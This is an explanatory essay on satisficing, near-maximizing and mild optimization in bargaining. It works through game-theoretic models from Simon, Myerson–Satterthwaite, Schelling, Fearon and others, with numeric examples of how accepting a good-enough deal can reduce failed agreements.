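# Satisficing and mild optimization in bargaining between agents

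## What does it mean for a bargainer to accept good enough?

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. They all want a deal but disagree over which one, because a term that favours one party is usually worse for another. Economists and game theorists have mostly studied bargainers who try to get as much as they can. A bargainer who satisfices instead takes an option once it is good enough. Mild optimization is a related idea from AI safety research, where designers have proposed systems that improve on ordinary behaviour by a limited amount instead of searching for the most extreme result. Both ideas bear on a familiar failure in bargaining, in which a party presses for the last bit of gain and wrecks an agreement that would have left everyone better off. Stopping earlier may save the agreement, but the party may also get less than it could have.

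### Two people and a pie

Suppose Ann and Bill can share a pie of size 1 if they agree on how to split it, and get nothing if they don't. The *surplus* is the total gain from agreeing rather than not agreeing, which here is 1. A party's *reservation value* is the least it can get from a deal without being worse off than with no deal. For Ann and Bill that is zero. The *bargaining zone* is the set of deals that give each party at least its reservation value, and here it contains every possible split. If Ann had a standing offer elsewhere worth 0.2, her reservation value would rise to 0.2. The surplus would shrink to 0.8, because she would have to give up that offer to make a deal with Bill, and the bargaining zone would lose every split that gives her less than 0.2.

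An *aspiration level* is the outcome a party treats as good enough, and it may lie well above the reservation value. Ann uses her reservation value to decide whether to walk away, and her aspiration level to decide whether to stop asking for more. Suppose she aspires to 0.4 of the pie and Bill to 0.45. This leaves a *bargaining slack* of 0.15, which is the surplus left once every party has received its aspiration level. Any split that gives Ann between 0.4 and 0.55 satisfies both of them, so the slack is also the width of this range. Their aspirations do not determine who gets the 0.15. If Bill opens by offering Ann 0.42, she accepts and he keeps 0.58. If Ann opens by asking for 0.55, Bill accepts and keeps 0.45.

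Now suppose Ann aspires to 0.6 and Bill to 0.55. The slack is −0.15, so their aspirations are incompatible. The bargaining zone has not changed, and any split that gives both of them something is still better than no deal, but they will get nothing if they hold to these aspirations. A satisficer with a high aspiration can therefore be more stubborn than a maximizer, who would accept 0.5 if convinced that nothing better was available. Adding parties makes the problem worse. Five parties who each want 0.22, slightly more than an equal fifth, want 1.1 in total.

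### Simon's house seller

The idea of an agent that stops at good enough goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, can attach a payoff to every outcome and can compute which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler agent that sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and looks for an option that leads to a satisfactory one.

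Simon's example was a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon wrote that a psychologist would draw the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory prices at the seller's aspiration level. An economist would draw it at his reservation value, the price that leaves him indifferent between selling and keeping the house. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, but a seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a two-valued scale of satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation of his preferences. Also, the seller may never get to compare the two offers, because buyers often come one at a time and he must accept or reject each offer before he sees the next. He therefore takes the first offer that meets his aspiration level.

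A maximizer in the same position would also set an acceptance price, so an observer would find it hard to tell the two apart. Simon showed in an appendix that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get if he does not sell that day and chooses well afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. He can expect $15,000 on the third day, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. Half the time he will sell on the second day, for $17,500 on average, and half the time he will sell on the third, for $15,000 on average. His expected price if he does not sell on the first day is therefore $16,250, which is his acceptance price for that day. Computing these prices requires the whole distribution of future offers, which Simon's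 seller does not have. He starts with a high price and adjusts it as he sees what people offer, until somebody meets it.

An agent's aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, a principle Simon called vague. Failed searches therefore tend to lower the aspiration until some option is satisfactory. Ann and Bill, stuck at 0.6 and 0.55, would lower their aspirations after enough failures. A more persistent agent keeps its aspiration and widens the search, which in a negotiation could mean looking for new terms to trade.

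Simon also had a version for groups, in which each member has a required payoff and the group looks for any option that meets all the requirements. Ann and Bill face this problem, and Simon noted that it may have no solution. When it has one, checking whether a plan meets a list of minimum requirements can take far less work than finding the best plan. He tried the method on two chess positions in which sixteen further moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and found that a player looking only for a clearly winning line could examine fewer than a hundred. The word "satisfice" came into use with his 1956 follow-up article, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, where he argued that organisms adapt well enough to meet their various needs without, in general, optimizing.

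### One offer, several kinds of agent

Writers on the subject often treat several agents that work differently as one thing. Suppose Bill offers Ann 0.45 of a pie. She can accept or demand 0.6. She believes Bill will agree to 0.6 with probability 0.8 and otherwise walk out for good, so the demand is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to her on average. A *maximizer*, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, makes the demand if its utility is its share of the pie. It takes a one-in-five risk of ending with nothing for an average gain of 0.03.

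A *threshold satisficer* with an aspiration level of 0.4 accepts 0.45 because it is above 0.4, and it ignores the other numbers. This is Simon's agent, and *satisficer* refers to it from here on.

A *near-maximizer* first calculates its best attainable expected payoff, 0.48, and then sets a *tolerance*, which is how far below that payoff it is willing to go. With a tolerance of 0.05, it can choose any option with an expected payoff of at least 0.43. Accepting Bill's offer and demanding 0.6 both qualify, and the definition does not determine which it chooses.

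A *satiable agent* is a maximizer whose utility stops rising once it has a certain amount. If that amount is 0.4, accepting gives it a utility of 0.4, while the demand gives it 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, because any share beyond 0.4 is worth nothing to it. The agent accepts because doing so maximizes its utility.

A *mild optimizer* is an agent designed to improve on ordinary behaviour by a limited amount. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. If that distribution describes ordinary negotiators, 70% of whom would accept 0.45 and 30% of whom would demand 0.6, then the quantilizer demands 0.6 more than 30% of the time. How much more depends on q. It never makes a threat that no ordinary negotiator would make.

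The satisficer, the near-maximizer and the satiable agent could all accept this first offer, which is probably why people confuse them. With different numbers, they would make different choices.

| Agent | Offer of 0.45, demand succeeds 80% of the time | Offer of 0.35, demand succeeds 80% of the time | Offer of 0.45, demand succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Demands 0.6 | Demands 0.6 | Demands 0.6 |
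| Satisficer, aspiration 0.4 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Near-maximizer, tolerance 0.05 | Content with either | Demands 0.6 | Demands 0.6 |
| Satiable agent, enough at 0.4 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Mild optimizer | Ordinary behaviour, tilted towards the demand | Ordinary behaviour, tilted towards the demand | Ordinary behaviour, tilted towards the demand |

When the offer drops to 0.35, the satisficer refuses because the offer is below its threshold. The satiable agent accepts, since a sure 0.35 beats a four-in-five chance of 0.4. If offered only 0.1, it would make the demand instead, like any other maximizer. When the demand becomes almost safe, it is worth 0.57, and the near-maximizer raises its minimum acceptable offer to 0.52, while the satisficer's threshold stays the same.

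An aspiration and a tolerance are interchangeable as long as the best attainable payoff is fixed. If that payoff is 0.48, an aspiration of 0.4 amounts to a tolerance of 0.08. If the best attainable payoff rises to 0.57, the same aspiration amounts to a tolerance of 0.17. The near-maximizer must also compute its best option before it can decide how far below it to stop, so it loses the saving in effort that was Simon's reason for satisficing.

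### Firms as truces

Simon's agent accepts good enough because it cannot work out what is best. Richard Cyert and James March added a second reason, other people's wishes, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, describes Simon as exploring the limits of rationality and March as exploring conflicts of interest. Cyert and March denied that a firm itself has a goal. They saw it as a coalition that managers, workers, owners and suppliers form despite their conflicting goals.

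Such a coalition can hold together without settling its conflicts if it treats each goal as a level to reach, an approach Cyert and March called acceptable-level decision rules. A sales department wants large stocks so that it never disappoints a customer, and a finance department wants small ones. No stock level is best for both, but both may tolerate a range of levels. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, describes the other devices in Cyert and March's account. Firms leave decisions to separate units, attend to their goals one after another so that nobody has to rank them, and adjust their organizational slack.

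Organizational slack is the difference between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to keep its members from leaving. It shows up as wages or dividends that are higher than necessary, or prices that are lower. It is related to bargaining slack and easy to confuse with it, but Cyert and March measured it from what would keep people in the firm, which is closer to a reservation value than to an aspiration. Suppose a firm has 100 to distribute among three groups that would leave if they got less than 25, 20 and 25, and that aspire to 30, 25 and 30. Its organizational slack is 30 (100 minus 70) and its bargaining slack is 15 (100 minus 85). If revenue falls to 90, every group can still have what it regards as enough. At 80, the firm can no longer meet all the aspirations, but it still has 10 more than it needs to keep everybody, so it survives if the groups lower their aspirations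 in time.

When slack runs low, a firm's goals can come into conflict. *Content and process* describes a study by Gaba and Greve (2019) of how airlines weighed safety against profit when they changed their fleets. Low profitability made the airlines respond more strongly to shortfalls in safety. The review attributes this to firms fearing for their survival when they fail on several goals at once, and then giving priority to the goal that seems vital to survival. Even in good times, managers who want to tighten performance have reason to treat slack as waste. In *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, Friedberg describes it as partly hidden reserves that people inside a firm use to escape the constraints management puts on them.

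Bargaining within a firm also differs from dividing a pie. Gibbons stresses Cyert and March's point that members of a firm often compensate each other with policy commitments rather than shares of a fixed sum. His example is a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The promise divides the gains and also changes what the school will produce. Members of a firm also have to keep working together, unlike strangers haggling over a house. Cyert and March give a good reason to think that modest demands help a standing coalition survive, but their account is much weaker evidence about one-off deals.

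### Stirling's satisficing negotiators

Around 2000 the engineer Wynn Stirling and his colleagues applied satisficing to negotiation between artificial agents. In *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* (2001), Stirling and Moon claimed that exclusive self-interest makes a negotiator pessimistic, defensive, and less able to accommodate anyone else. An agent that insists on the best possible outcome for itself cannot lower its standards when talks stall. They wanted an agent that could, and they thought Simon's version of satisficing was not suited to this.

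Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, call Simon's aspiration levels arbitrary. An agent that sets its level too low may settle for less than it could have got, and if it sets the level too high, no option qualifies. Picking a sensible level is hard without first finding the best option, which is the work satisficing was supposed to avoid. The problem is worse with several agents, because what satisfies one may depend on what satisfies another.

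So they changed the test. Simon compares an option with a standard that comes from outside it. Stirling compares the option's own benefits with its own costs. In the formal version each option u gets a selectability S(u), its share of the total benefit on offer, and a rejectability R(u), its share of the total cost. Both sets of numbers add up to 1. An option is good enough if

S(u) ≥ c × R(u),

where c is an index of caution, normally 1. Suppose Ann is choosing between opening demands of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with benefits of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45 and costs, here mostly the risk of a breakdown, of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The first two demands pass. The demand for 0.6 fails, although it has the largest benefit, because it carries even more of the cost. Simon's satisficer with an aspiration of 0.5 would sort them the other way, rejecting 0.4 and welcoming 0.6.

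Stirling and Moon proved that if c is at most 1, some option always passes, so the set of acceptable options is never empty. But because the test uses shares of the total, an option passes even when every option is terrible, whereas Simon's agent could reject them all.

For several agents, Stirling and Moon define the same test over joint choices and prove the Negotiation Theorem, which says that any option that is good enough for one agent forms part of some joint choice that is good enough for the group. No agent is therefore shut out of the talks from the start. The theorem does not guarantee a joint choice that is good enough for both the group and each member separately. To get one, the agents may have to lower c. Stirling and Moon note that some value between 0 and 1 always suffices, but this is not very reassuring, because every option passes at c = 0. An agent may set a floor below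 which it will not lower c, and if it reaches the floor before the others agree, the talks fail, much as they do for Ann and Bill at 0.6 and 0.55. A lower c also does not always make an agent more yielding. For Ann, it means accepting more risk of a breakdown, and her demand for 0.6 passes at c = 0.75.

The claim about defensiveness rests on argument, not an experiment. Stirling's agents also differ from maximizers in two ways. They accept good enough, and their preferences can depend on what other agents prefer. Stirling and Moon grant that a maximizer can defer to others if someone rewrites its utility function to include their interests, though they dismiss this as a trick. Such a maximizer might cooperate just as well, so if Stirling's negotiators do reach agreement more easily, the reason could be their concern for each other rather than their willingness to accept good enough.

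## Why do maximizers fail to reach deals that would benefit both?

Two maximizers who know everything about each other have no obvious reason to fail to reach a deal. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 model, they take turns proposing how to split a pie that shrinks while they wait. If they are equally patient, the first proposer asks for slightly more than half and the other accepts at once, because it would lose more than it gained by waiting for its turn to propose. Yet many if not most real negotiations involve some delay, as Wolitzky (2024) teaches MIT students in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, and some end in strikes, lawsuits or wars. Economists have several explanations for these failures, and a willingness to accept a good enough deal would help with some of them much more than with others.

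### Hidden reservation values

Suppose a seller owns an object that is worth c to her and v to a buyer (their reservation values). Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade creates a surplus of v − c whenever v is above c, which happens half the time. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple procedure in which the buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

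If both submitted their true values, every worthwhile trade would happen. But a buyer with v = 0.6 who faces an honest seller can expect a gain of 0.09 from bidding 0.6 and 0.12 from bidding 0.4. The lower bid loses some trades but lowers the price of the rest. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than c.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. To find one, suppose the seller's ask rises in a straight line with c, starting from a lowest ask of A. The buyer considers raising his bid b by a tiny amount. This wins him extra sales from sellers who ask about b, each worth v − b to him. It also raises the price, by half the increase in his bid, on all the sales he would have made anyway, to sellers who ask between A and b. The two effects balance when

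v − b = (b − A)/2, so b = 2v/3 + A/3.

By the same reasoning, if H is the buyer's highest bid, the seller's best ask is 2c/3 + H/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with c = 0, so A = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with v = 1, so H = 2/3 + A/3. Solving these gives A = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and therefore

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the buyer bids 0.483, the seller asks 0.517, and they lose a surplus of 0.2. They trade 28% of the time instead of 50%, and the expected surplus is 9/64 (about 0.141) instead of 1/6 (about 0.167). They lose 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the surplus, because each lost trade would have produced a surplus of less than 1/4.

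Changing the bargaining procedure, for example by adding a mediator or several rounds of offers, cannot fully solve the problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value, and whose ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps. If both take part voluntarily, both maximize their own expected gain and no outsider subsidizes them, no procedure can produce a trade every time v is above c and at no other time.

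The proof treats every procedure as equivalent to one in which the parties report their values to a mediator and have no reason to lie. To keep the buyer from understating his value, the procedure must let him keep enough of the gain when he reports a high one, and the seller needs a similar reward for reporting a low one. In the example with values from 0 to 1, these rewards average 1/3 in total, twice the gain from the trades, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that without a subsidy, Chatterjee and Samuelson's 9/64 is the best any procedure can achieve. Chatterjee and Samuelson's game also has much worse equilibria. For example, if the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and they never trade.

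The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, which either party may refuse, then produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assumed that the parties care only about their average gain. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk.

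There is fairly good evidence that private information causes real disputes. Wolitzky reports field studies in which strikes seem to become more common and last longer as uncertainty about private information increases. Laboratory studies also find that private information changes how people bargain, but they don't provide strong evidence that people play the equilibria theorists calculate.

Hidden values also prevent fewer deals if a party can't stick to its price. Suppose everyone knows that the object is worth nothing to the seller, and only the buyer's value is hidden. If she can make one final offer, she asks for 0.5 and loses half the possible sales, partly because she can refuse to bargain further. But if she can quickly make a new offer, the buyer expects a lower price and waits. In the model Wolitzky presents, her opening price falls towards zero as the time between offers shrinks,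 and she sells almost at once. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

### Demands that bargainers cannot take back

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that bargaining power often comes from giving up the freedom to concede, rather than from strength, wealth or skill. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. If he simply announces that he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. He has turned an aspiration into a reservation value, and a seller who sees this can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

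The seller can use the same tactic. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as binding. If the parties talk face to face, the first to make a binding offer wins. If they bargain by letter, the buyer may bind himself to $16,000 while a letter binding the seller to $19,000 is already in the post. They are then committed to incompatible prices, although both would have preferred either price to no sale. Schelling saw a similar risk when union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders cannot accept less than they demand. He also noticed that a bargainer may gain from being unreachable, because news of the other side's commitment then can't deter him from making his own.

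In the game theorist John Nash's demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie. Each gets what they demanded if the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, and otherwise both get nothing. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that 50-50, 70-30, 80-20 and every other exact division are all equilibria, so best replies alone don't determine what to demand. There are also equilibria in which players randomize. If each demands 0.3 of the pie with probability 3/7 and 0.7 with probability 4/7, either demand yields 0.3 on average, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. But about a third of the time, both demand 0.7 and get nothing.

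In Rasmusen's model, each player chooses how tough to be. Greater toughness brings a larger share if the talks succeed but makes them more likely to fail. Being tougher is therefore a form of *brinkmanship*, raising the risk of a breakdown that hurts both sides in order to win a larger share. In his first example, with toughness x for one player and y for the other, the first player's share is x/(x + y) and the chance of a breakdown is (x + y)/12. If both choose 1, each can expect 0.42 of the pie. But either could expect 0.51 by raising its toughness to about 2.5 if the other stayed at 1. In equilibrium both choose 3, the talks fail half the time, and each expects only 0.25. The example illustrates how brinkmanship works, but it can't be used to estimate how often brinkmanship ruins real negotiations, because Rasmusen could make the equilibrium risk as small as he liked by making the chance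 of a breakdown rise more steeply with toughness.

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) turned Schelling's argument into a formal model. Wolitzky describes it as a two-stage game. Each player first demands a share, then privately learns the cost of backing down and decides whether to do so. If the demands are incompatible and neither player backs down, there is no deal. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports Crawford's surprising result that when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

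A simpler game helps to explain why weak commitments can lead to disagreement. Suppose an attempt to commit succeeds with probability q. If only one party succeeds, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If both succeed, they get nothing, and if neither does, each gets 0.5. With q = 0.2, a party does better by trying to commit whatever the other does. Trying raises its expected share from 0.5 to 0.56 if the other doesn't try, and from 0.44 to 0.48 if the other does. Both therefore try, the talks fail 4% of the time, and each expects 0.48 when they could have had 0.5. With q = 0.8, a party that expects the other to try does better by holding back, because two attempts would probably both succeed and leave them with nothing. An equilibrium with no disagreement is then possible.

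### Waiting for the other side to give in

A bargainer can also benefit from seeming unable to concede. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied two parties who each have a small chance of being obstinate. An obstinate party always demands the same share, accepts any offer that meets it and rejects anything lower. Abreu and Gul call this type irrational, but it is also a satisficer whose aspiration level never falls. A flexible party can imitate an obstinate one by making the same demand and refusing to move.

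Suppose Ann and Bill each demand 0.6 of a pie, and each loses 10% of the value of any deal for every month they wait. Ann could accept Bill's terms today and get 0.4. If she waits a month, she loses 0.04, but if Bill gives in during that month, she gets 0.6, a gain of 0.2. So she is indifferent between waiting and conceding if Bill gives in at a rate of about 20% a month. Bill is in the same position, and in equilibrium each of them, if flexible, concedes at a random time, chosen so that the overall rate is 20%. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*.

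The longer Bill holds out, the more likely it is that he really is obstinate. If the chance was 1% at the start, it reaches 100% after about 23 months, by which time any flexible party has conceded. Only two obstinate parties, a one-in-10,000 combination, never agree. Every other pair eventually agrees, but the delay makes the deal worth less to them. Since Ann is indifferent at the start between waiting and giving in, her expected payoff is the 0.4 she could have had immediately. The same is true of Bill, so a fifth of the pie is lost on average.

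Ann can raise both payoffs by asking for less. If she demands 0.5 and Bill still demands 0.6, a flexible Bill is now in the weaker position and, by the same calculation, gives in immediately about 60% of the time in equilibrium. Ann's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.46 and Bill's from 0.4 to 0.5. A maximizer who understands the war of attrition therefore has a selfish reason to make modest demands. Abreu and Gul proved that delay and waste disappear as the chance of obstinacy goes to zero. In that limit, if many different obstinate demands are possible, the parties' shares depend on their patience, as in Rubinstein's model.

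In the model, Ann and Bill have little reason to meet in the middle, because a party that softens its demand shows that it is flexible. The other side then has good reason to hold firm, and the party that softened gets little more than if it had given in completely. This is the least realistic part of the theory. Wolitzky notes that real bargainers compromise and split the difference much more often than the model implies, and sometimes never agree at all.

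### Promises that bargainers cannot keep

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight despite the losses war brings. If two states have equal chances of winning a territory worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Any lasting division that gives each more than 0.4 would be better for both than war.

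Fearon gave three explanations of war that don't rely on leaders being irrational. States have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. And some prizes are hard to divide, although Fearon thought this less important because states can compensate each other in other ways. *Conflict*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, lists shifts in power, information problems and indivisible prizes as possible causes of conflict between AI agents, or between them and humans.

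Shifting power can prevent a deal even if both sides know everything. Suppose the territory yields its value of 1 in equal parts over ten years. One state is growing stronger, and next year its neighbour will have only a 20% chance of winning a war. The rising state would promise its neighbour 0.45 of the total. But next year 0.9 of the value will remain, and the rising state could expect 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.62 from fighting for it. It will then leave its neighbour no more than 0.28, whatever it promised. Even if the rising state hands over the entire first year's income of 0.1, the neighbour can count on at most 0.38, so it attacks now because it expects 0.4 from war.

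Schelling's bargainers fail to reach a deal because they can bind themselves to demands, whereas Fearon's commitment problem arises when bargainers have no way to make their promises binding. An institution that made all commitments enforceable would solve Fearon's problem but could make Schelling's worse.

### Bargaining programs chosen in advance

Advanced AI systems might be able to make such commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who can make credible commitments that humans can't. Before they bargain, each chooses a *program* that determines its demands and what it will do if the talks fail, and that can take the other agent's program into account. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least 50% and fight if they disagree. This allows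 an equal split with a program that will settle for half, but leads to a fight if Bob's program insists on 70%.

The agents don't have to choose their programs all at once. Alice can commit to a few constraints, such as a minimum share, and leave the rest until she has thought more or developed better ways of making commitments. She can also hand the remaining decisions to a successor. She can choose what to learn about Bob's commitments too, and may deliberately make it impossible for herself to find out what they are. Bob gains nothing from rushing into a high demand if he knows that it can't influence her. As DiGiovanni notes, blocking this information is risky because Bob may do the same, which would bring back the problem of Schelling's crossed letters.

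DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information. This rules out hidden reservation values and broken promises as causes of failure, but the agents may still commit to incompatible demands. Alice could guard against this by waiting to see Bob's program and adapting to it, but if Bob expects her to adapt, he has a reason to demand more.

DiGiovanni also doesn't assume that the agents maximize expected utility or reach an equilibrium. Nash, Crawford, and Abreu and Gul looked for strategies that are best replies to each other. Two AI agents that have never met may guess wrong about each other's programs, so their bargaining could fail more often than it would in any equilibrium. DiGiovanni's model is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen. He also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, either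 of which could push agents towards compatible demands. He accepts that real agents will have private information and imperfect commitments, but doesn't expect these to change much about the most promising remedies, such as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

### Which failures could tolerance prevent?

Tolerance most directly affects greedy bids. The buyer gains an expected 0.03 by bidding 0.4 for something worth 0.6 to him, and a buyer willing to forgo that gain could bid honestly. Satisficers in the same trading game could therefore complete some of the trades that maximizers lose, even though neither party knows the other's value. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each party takes every expected gain it can get.

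Satisficing could also help prevent incompatible demands. In the commitment game with q = 0.2, a party never gains more than 0.06 by trying to commit. Two near-maximizers with a tolerance of 0.06 could therefore accept not trying, and if both held back, each would get 0.5 instead of 0.48. However, if only one holds back, it can expect 0.44 while the other expects 0.56. Satisficers also need low aspirations here, because two that each insist on 0.6 will never agree.

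Tolerance helps much less when bargainers can't keep their promises. To stay at peace, the threatened state in the example would have to give up 0.02 if the rising state is as generous next year as its interests allow, and 0.22 if the rising state drives the hardest possible bargain. Restraint by the rising state would be more useful. If it would always be content with 0.55, it would have no reason to break its promise to leave the threatened state 0.45. But the threatened state would have to be sure of this years in advance, and Simon expected an agent's aspirations to rise when satisfactory options become easier to find, as they would for a state growing stronger.

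## How much failed bargaining does a small tolerance remove?

Satisficers and near-maximizers could avoid some of the failures that maximizers run into. How many they avoid depends on how much they are willing to give up, and on what they pick when several options are good enough. Three cases are simple enough to work out in full: a buyer and a seller, a state that threatens its neighbour, and ten owners who must all consent to a project.

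### Two traders who each want a margin

In Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose both are satisficers who treat a gain of m as good enough. The buyer bids v − m and the seller asks c + m, so neither can gain less than m from a trade. They trade if v − c is at least 2m, which means the bargaining slack isn't negative.

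The chance of a surplus close to s is proportional to 1 − s, because a large surplus needs both a high v and a low c. Adding up s × (1 − s) over every surplus from 2m to 1 gives

expected surplus = 1/6 − 2m² + 8m³/3.

| Margin m | Worthwhile trades completed | Expected surplus | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.167 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 0.162 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.149 | 10% |
| 0.125 | 56% | 0.141 | 16% |
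| 0.2 | 36% | 0.108 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.083 | 50% |

At m = 1/8, the satisficers complete the same trades as the maximizers in the linear equilibrium, who also trade only when the surplus is at least 1/4. Satisficers therefore do better than maximizers only if m is below 1/8. Small margins do little harm, because the trades they prevent would have produced little surplus. But the definition of a satisficer doesn't require m to be small, and the loss grows roughly with the square of m. Two satisficers used to a margin of 0.2 lose more than twice as much surplus as two maximizers.

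Near-maximizers have a tolerance instead of a fixed margin. Suppose every buyer adds 0.05 to the bid a maximizer would make in the linear equilibrium, and every seller takes 0.05 off her ask. They now trade whenever v exceeds c by at least 0.1, and the expected surplus rises from 0.141 to 0.162. Any of them could do better by going back to a harder price, but by at most 0.005. Buyers with low values bid more than the object is worth to them, but they also lose no more than 0.005 on average. A tolerance of 0.005 therefore recovers about four-fifths of the surplus that maximizers fail to realize. With a tolerance of 0.014, buyers and sellers could change their prices by 1/12 instead of 0.05 and complete every worthwhile trade, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result no longer applies when agents are willing to forgo even fairly small gains.

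The traders could also use the same tolerance to bargain harder. If every buyer bids 0.05 less than a maximizer would and every seller asks 0.05 more, each is still within 0.005 of a best reply. They then trade only when v exceeds c by at least 0.4, and the expected surplus falls to 0.108. Traders with a tolerance of 0.005 could therefore complete 81% of the worthwhile trades or 36%. All these figures are for two traders of the same kind, and a satisficer paired with a maximizer would fare differently.

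### A threat against an opponent with unknown costs

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon describes a state that can seize part of a disputed territory and leave its neighbour to acquiesce or fight. If the first state knows how much its neighbour would lose by fighting, it takes the most its neighbour will accept without fighting, and there is no war. If it doesn't know, taking more brings a larger gain if the neighbour acquiesces but also a greater risk of war. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off. Fearon shows that under very broad conditions, the first state's best choice carries some risk of war, provided its own costs of fighting are not too large.

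A version with numbers is easy to solve. Let the territory be worth 1, and suppose that A demands d more than the share it could expect to win in a fight. Fighting would cost A an amount k. It would cost B an amount that A doesn't know, equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. B fights if its cost is below d, so the risk of a fight is d/C. Compared with demanding only its expected share, A gains

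d × (1 − d/C) − k × d/C

on average. If A raises its demand by a tiny amount, it wins that amount from every B whose cost is above d, but it provokes a fight with any B whose cost was just above d, and loses d + k. The two effects balance when C − d = d + k, so A's best demand is

d* = (C − k)/2.

With C = 0.2 and k = 0.05, A's best demand is 0.075. The risk of a fight is then 37.5%, and A's average gain is 0.028, or 2.8% of what is at stake. The fights destroy 0.033 on average, more than A gains, but B bears part of this loss.

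If A demands d instead of d*, it loses only (d − d*)²/C. With a tolerance of 0.005, it is content with any demand between 0.043 and 0.107, so the risk of a fight ranges from 22% to 53%. If A always chooses the lowest demand in this range, it gives up 0.005 and the expected damage falls by more than half, from 0.033 to 0.016. If it chooses at random within the range, the average risk is still 37.5% and the expected damage rises slightly, to 0.034. Tolerance therefore reduces conflict here only if something directs A towards the lower demands.

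A small tolerance can remove a large part of the risk that bargaining fails, but not all of it. Cutting the risk by 10 percentage points reduces A's payoff by only 0.002. Cutting it by 20 points reduces the payoff by 0.008, and removing it altogether reduces the payoff by 0.028.

A Simonian satisficer would instead demand exactly the share it aspired to. If A aspired to 0.03 more than its expected share, the risk of failure would be 15%, well below the maximizer's, but at 0.1 more it would be 50%. Whether satisficing helps therefore depends on the aspiration level, as it did with the traders' margins.

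### Small losses that matter to other people

A's payoff curve is flat at the top, so A loses very little by moving slightly away from its best demand, while B's payoff can change much more because its curve isn't flat there. If A lowers its demand from 0.075 to 0.065, A loses 0.0005 and B gains 0.0065, thirteen times as much.

The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built on this asymmetry in two papers in 1985. They called behaviour *near-rational* if the person would gain very little by switching to the best available option. In one of their models, some firms leave their wages and prices unchanged when the money supply changes. For small shocks, each of these firms loses very little, because its loss shrinks with the square of the shock. But the effect on output and employment shrinks only in proportion to the shock, so keeping wages and prices fixed can cause a recession that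 matters much more than the firms' own losses.

Akerlof and Yellen's argument supports tolerance in one way, because a bargainer can do a lot for the other side while giving up little. But the firms in their argument weren't trying to help anyone, and the firms' near-rational behaviour made things worse. The mathematics is the same whether a small departure from the best choice helps other people or harms them.

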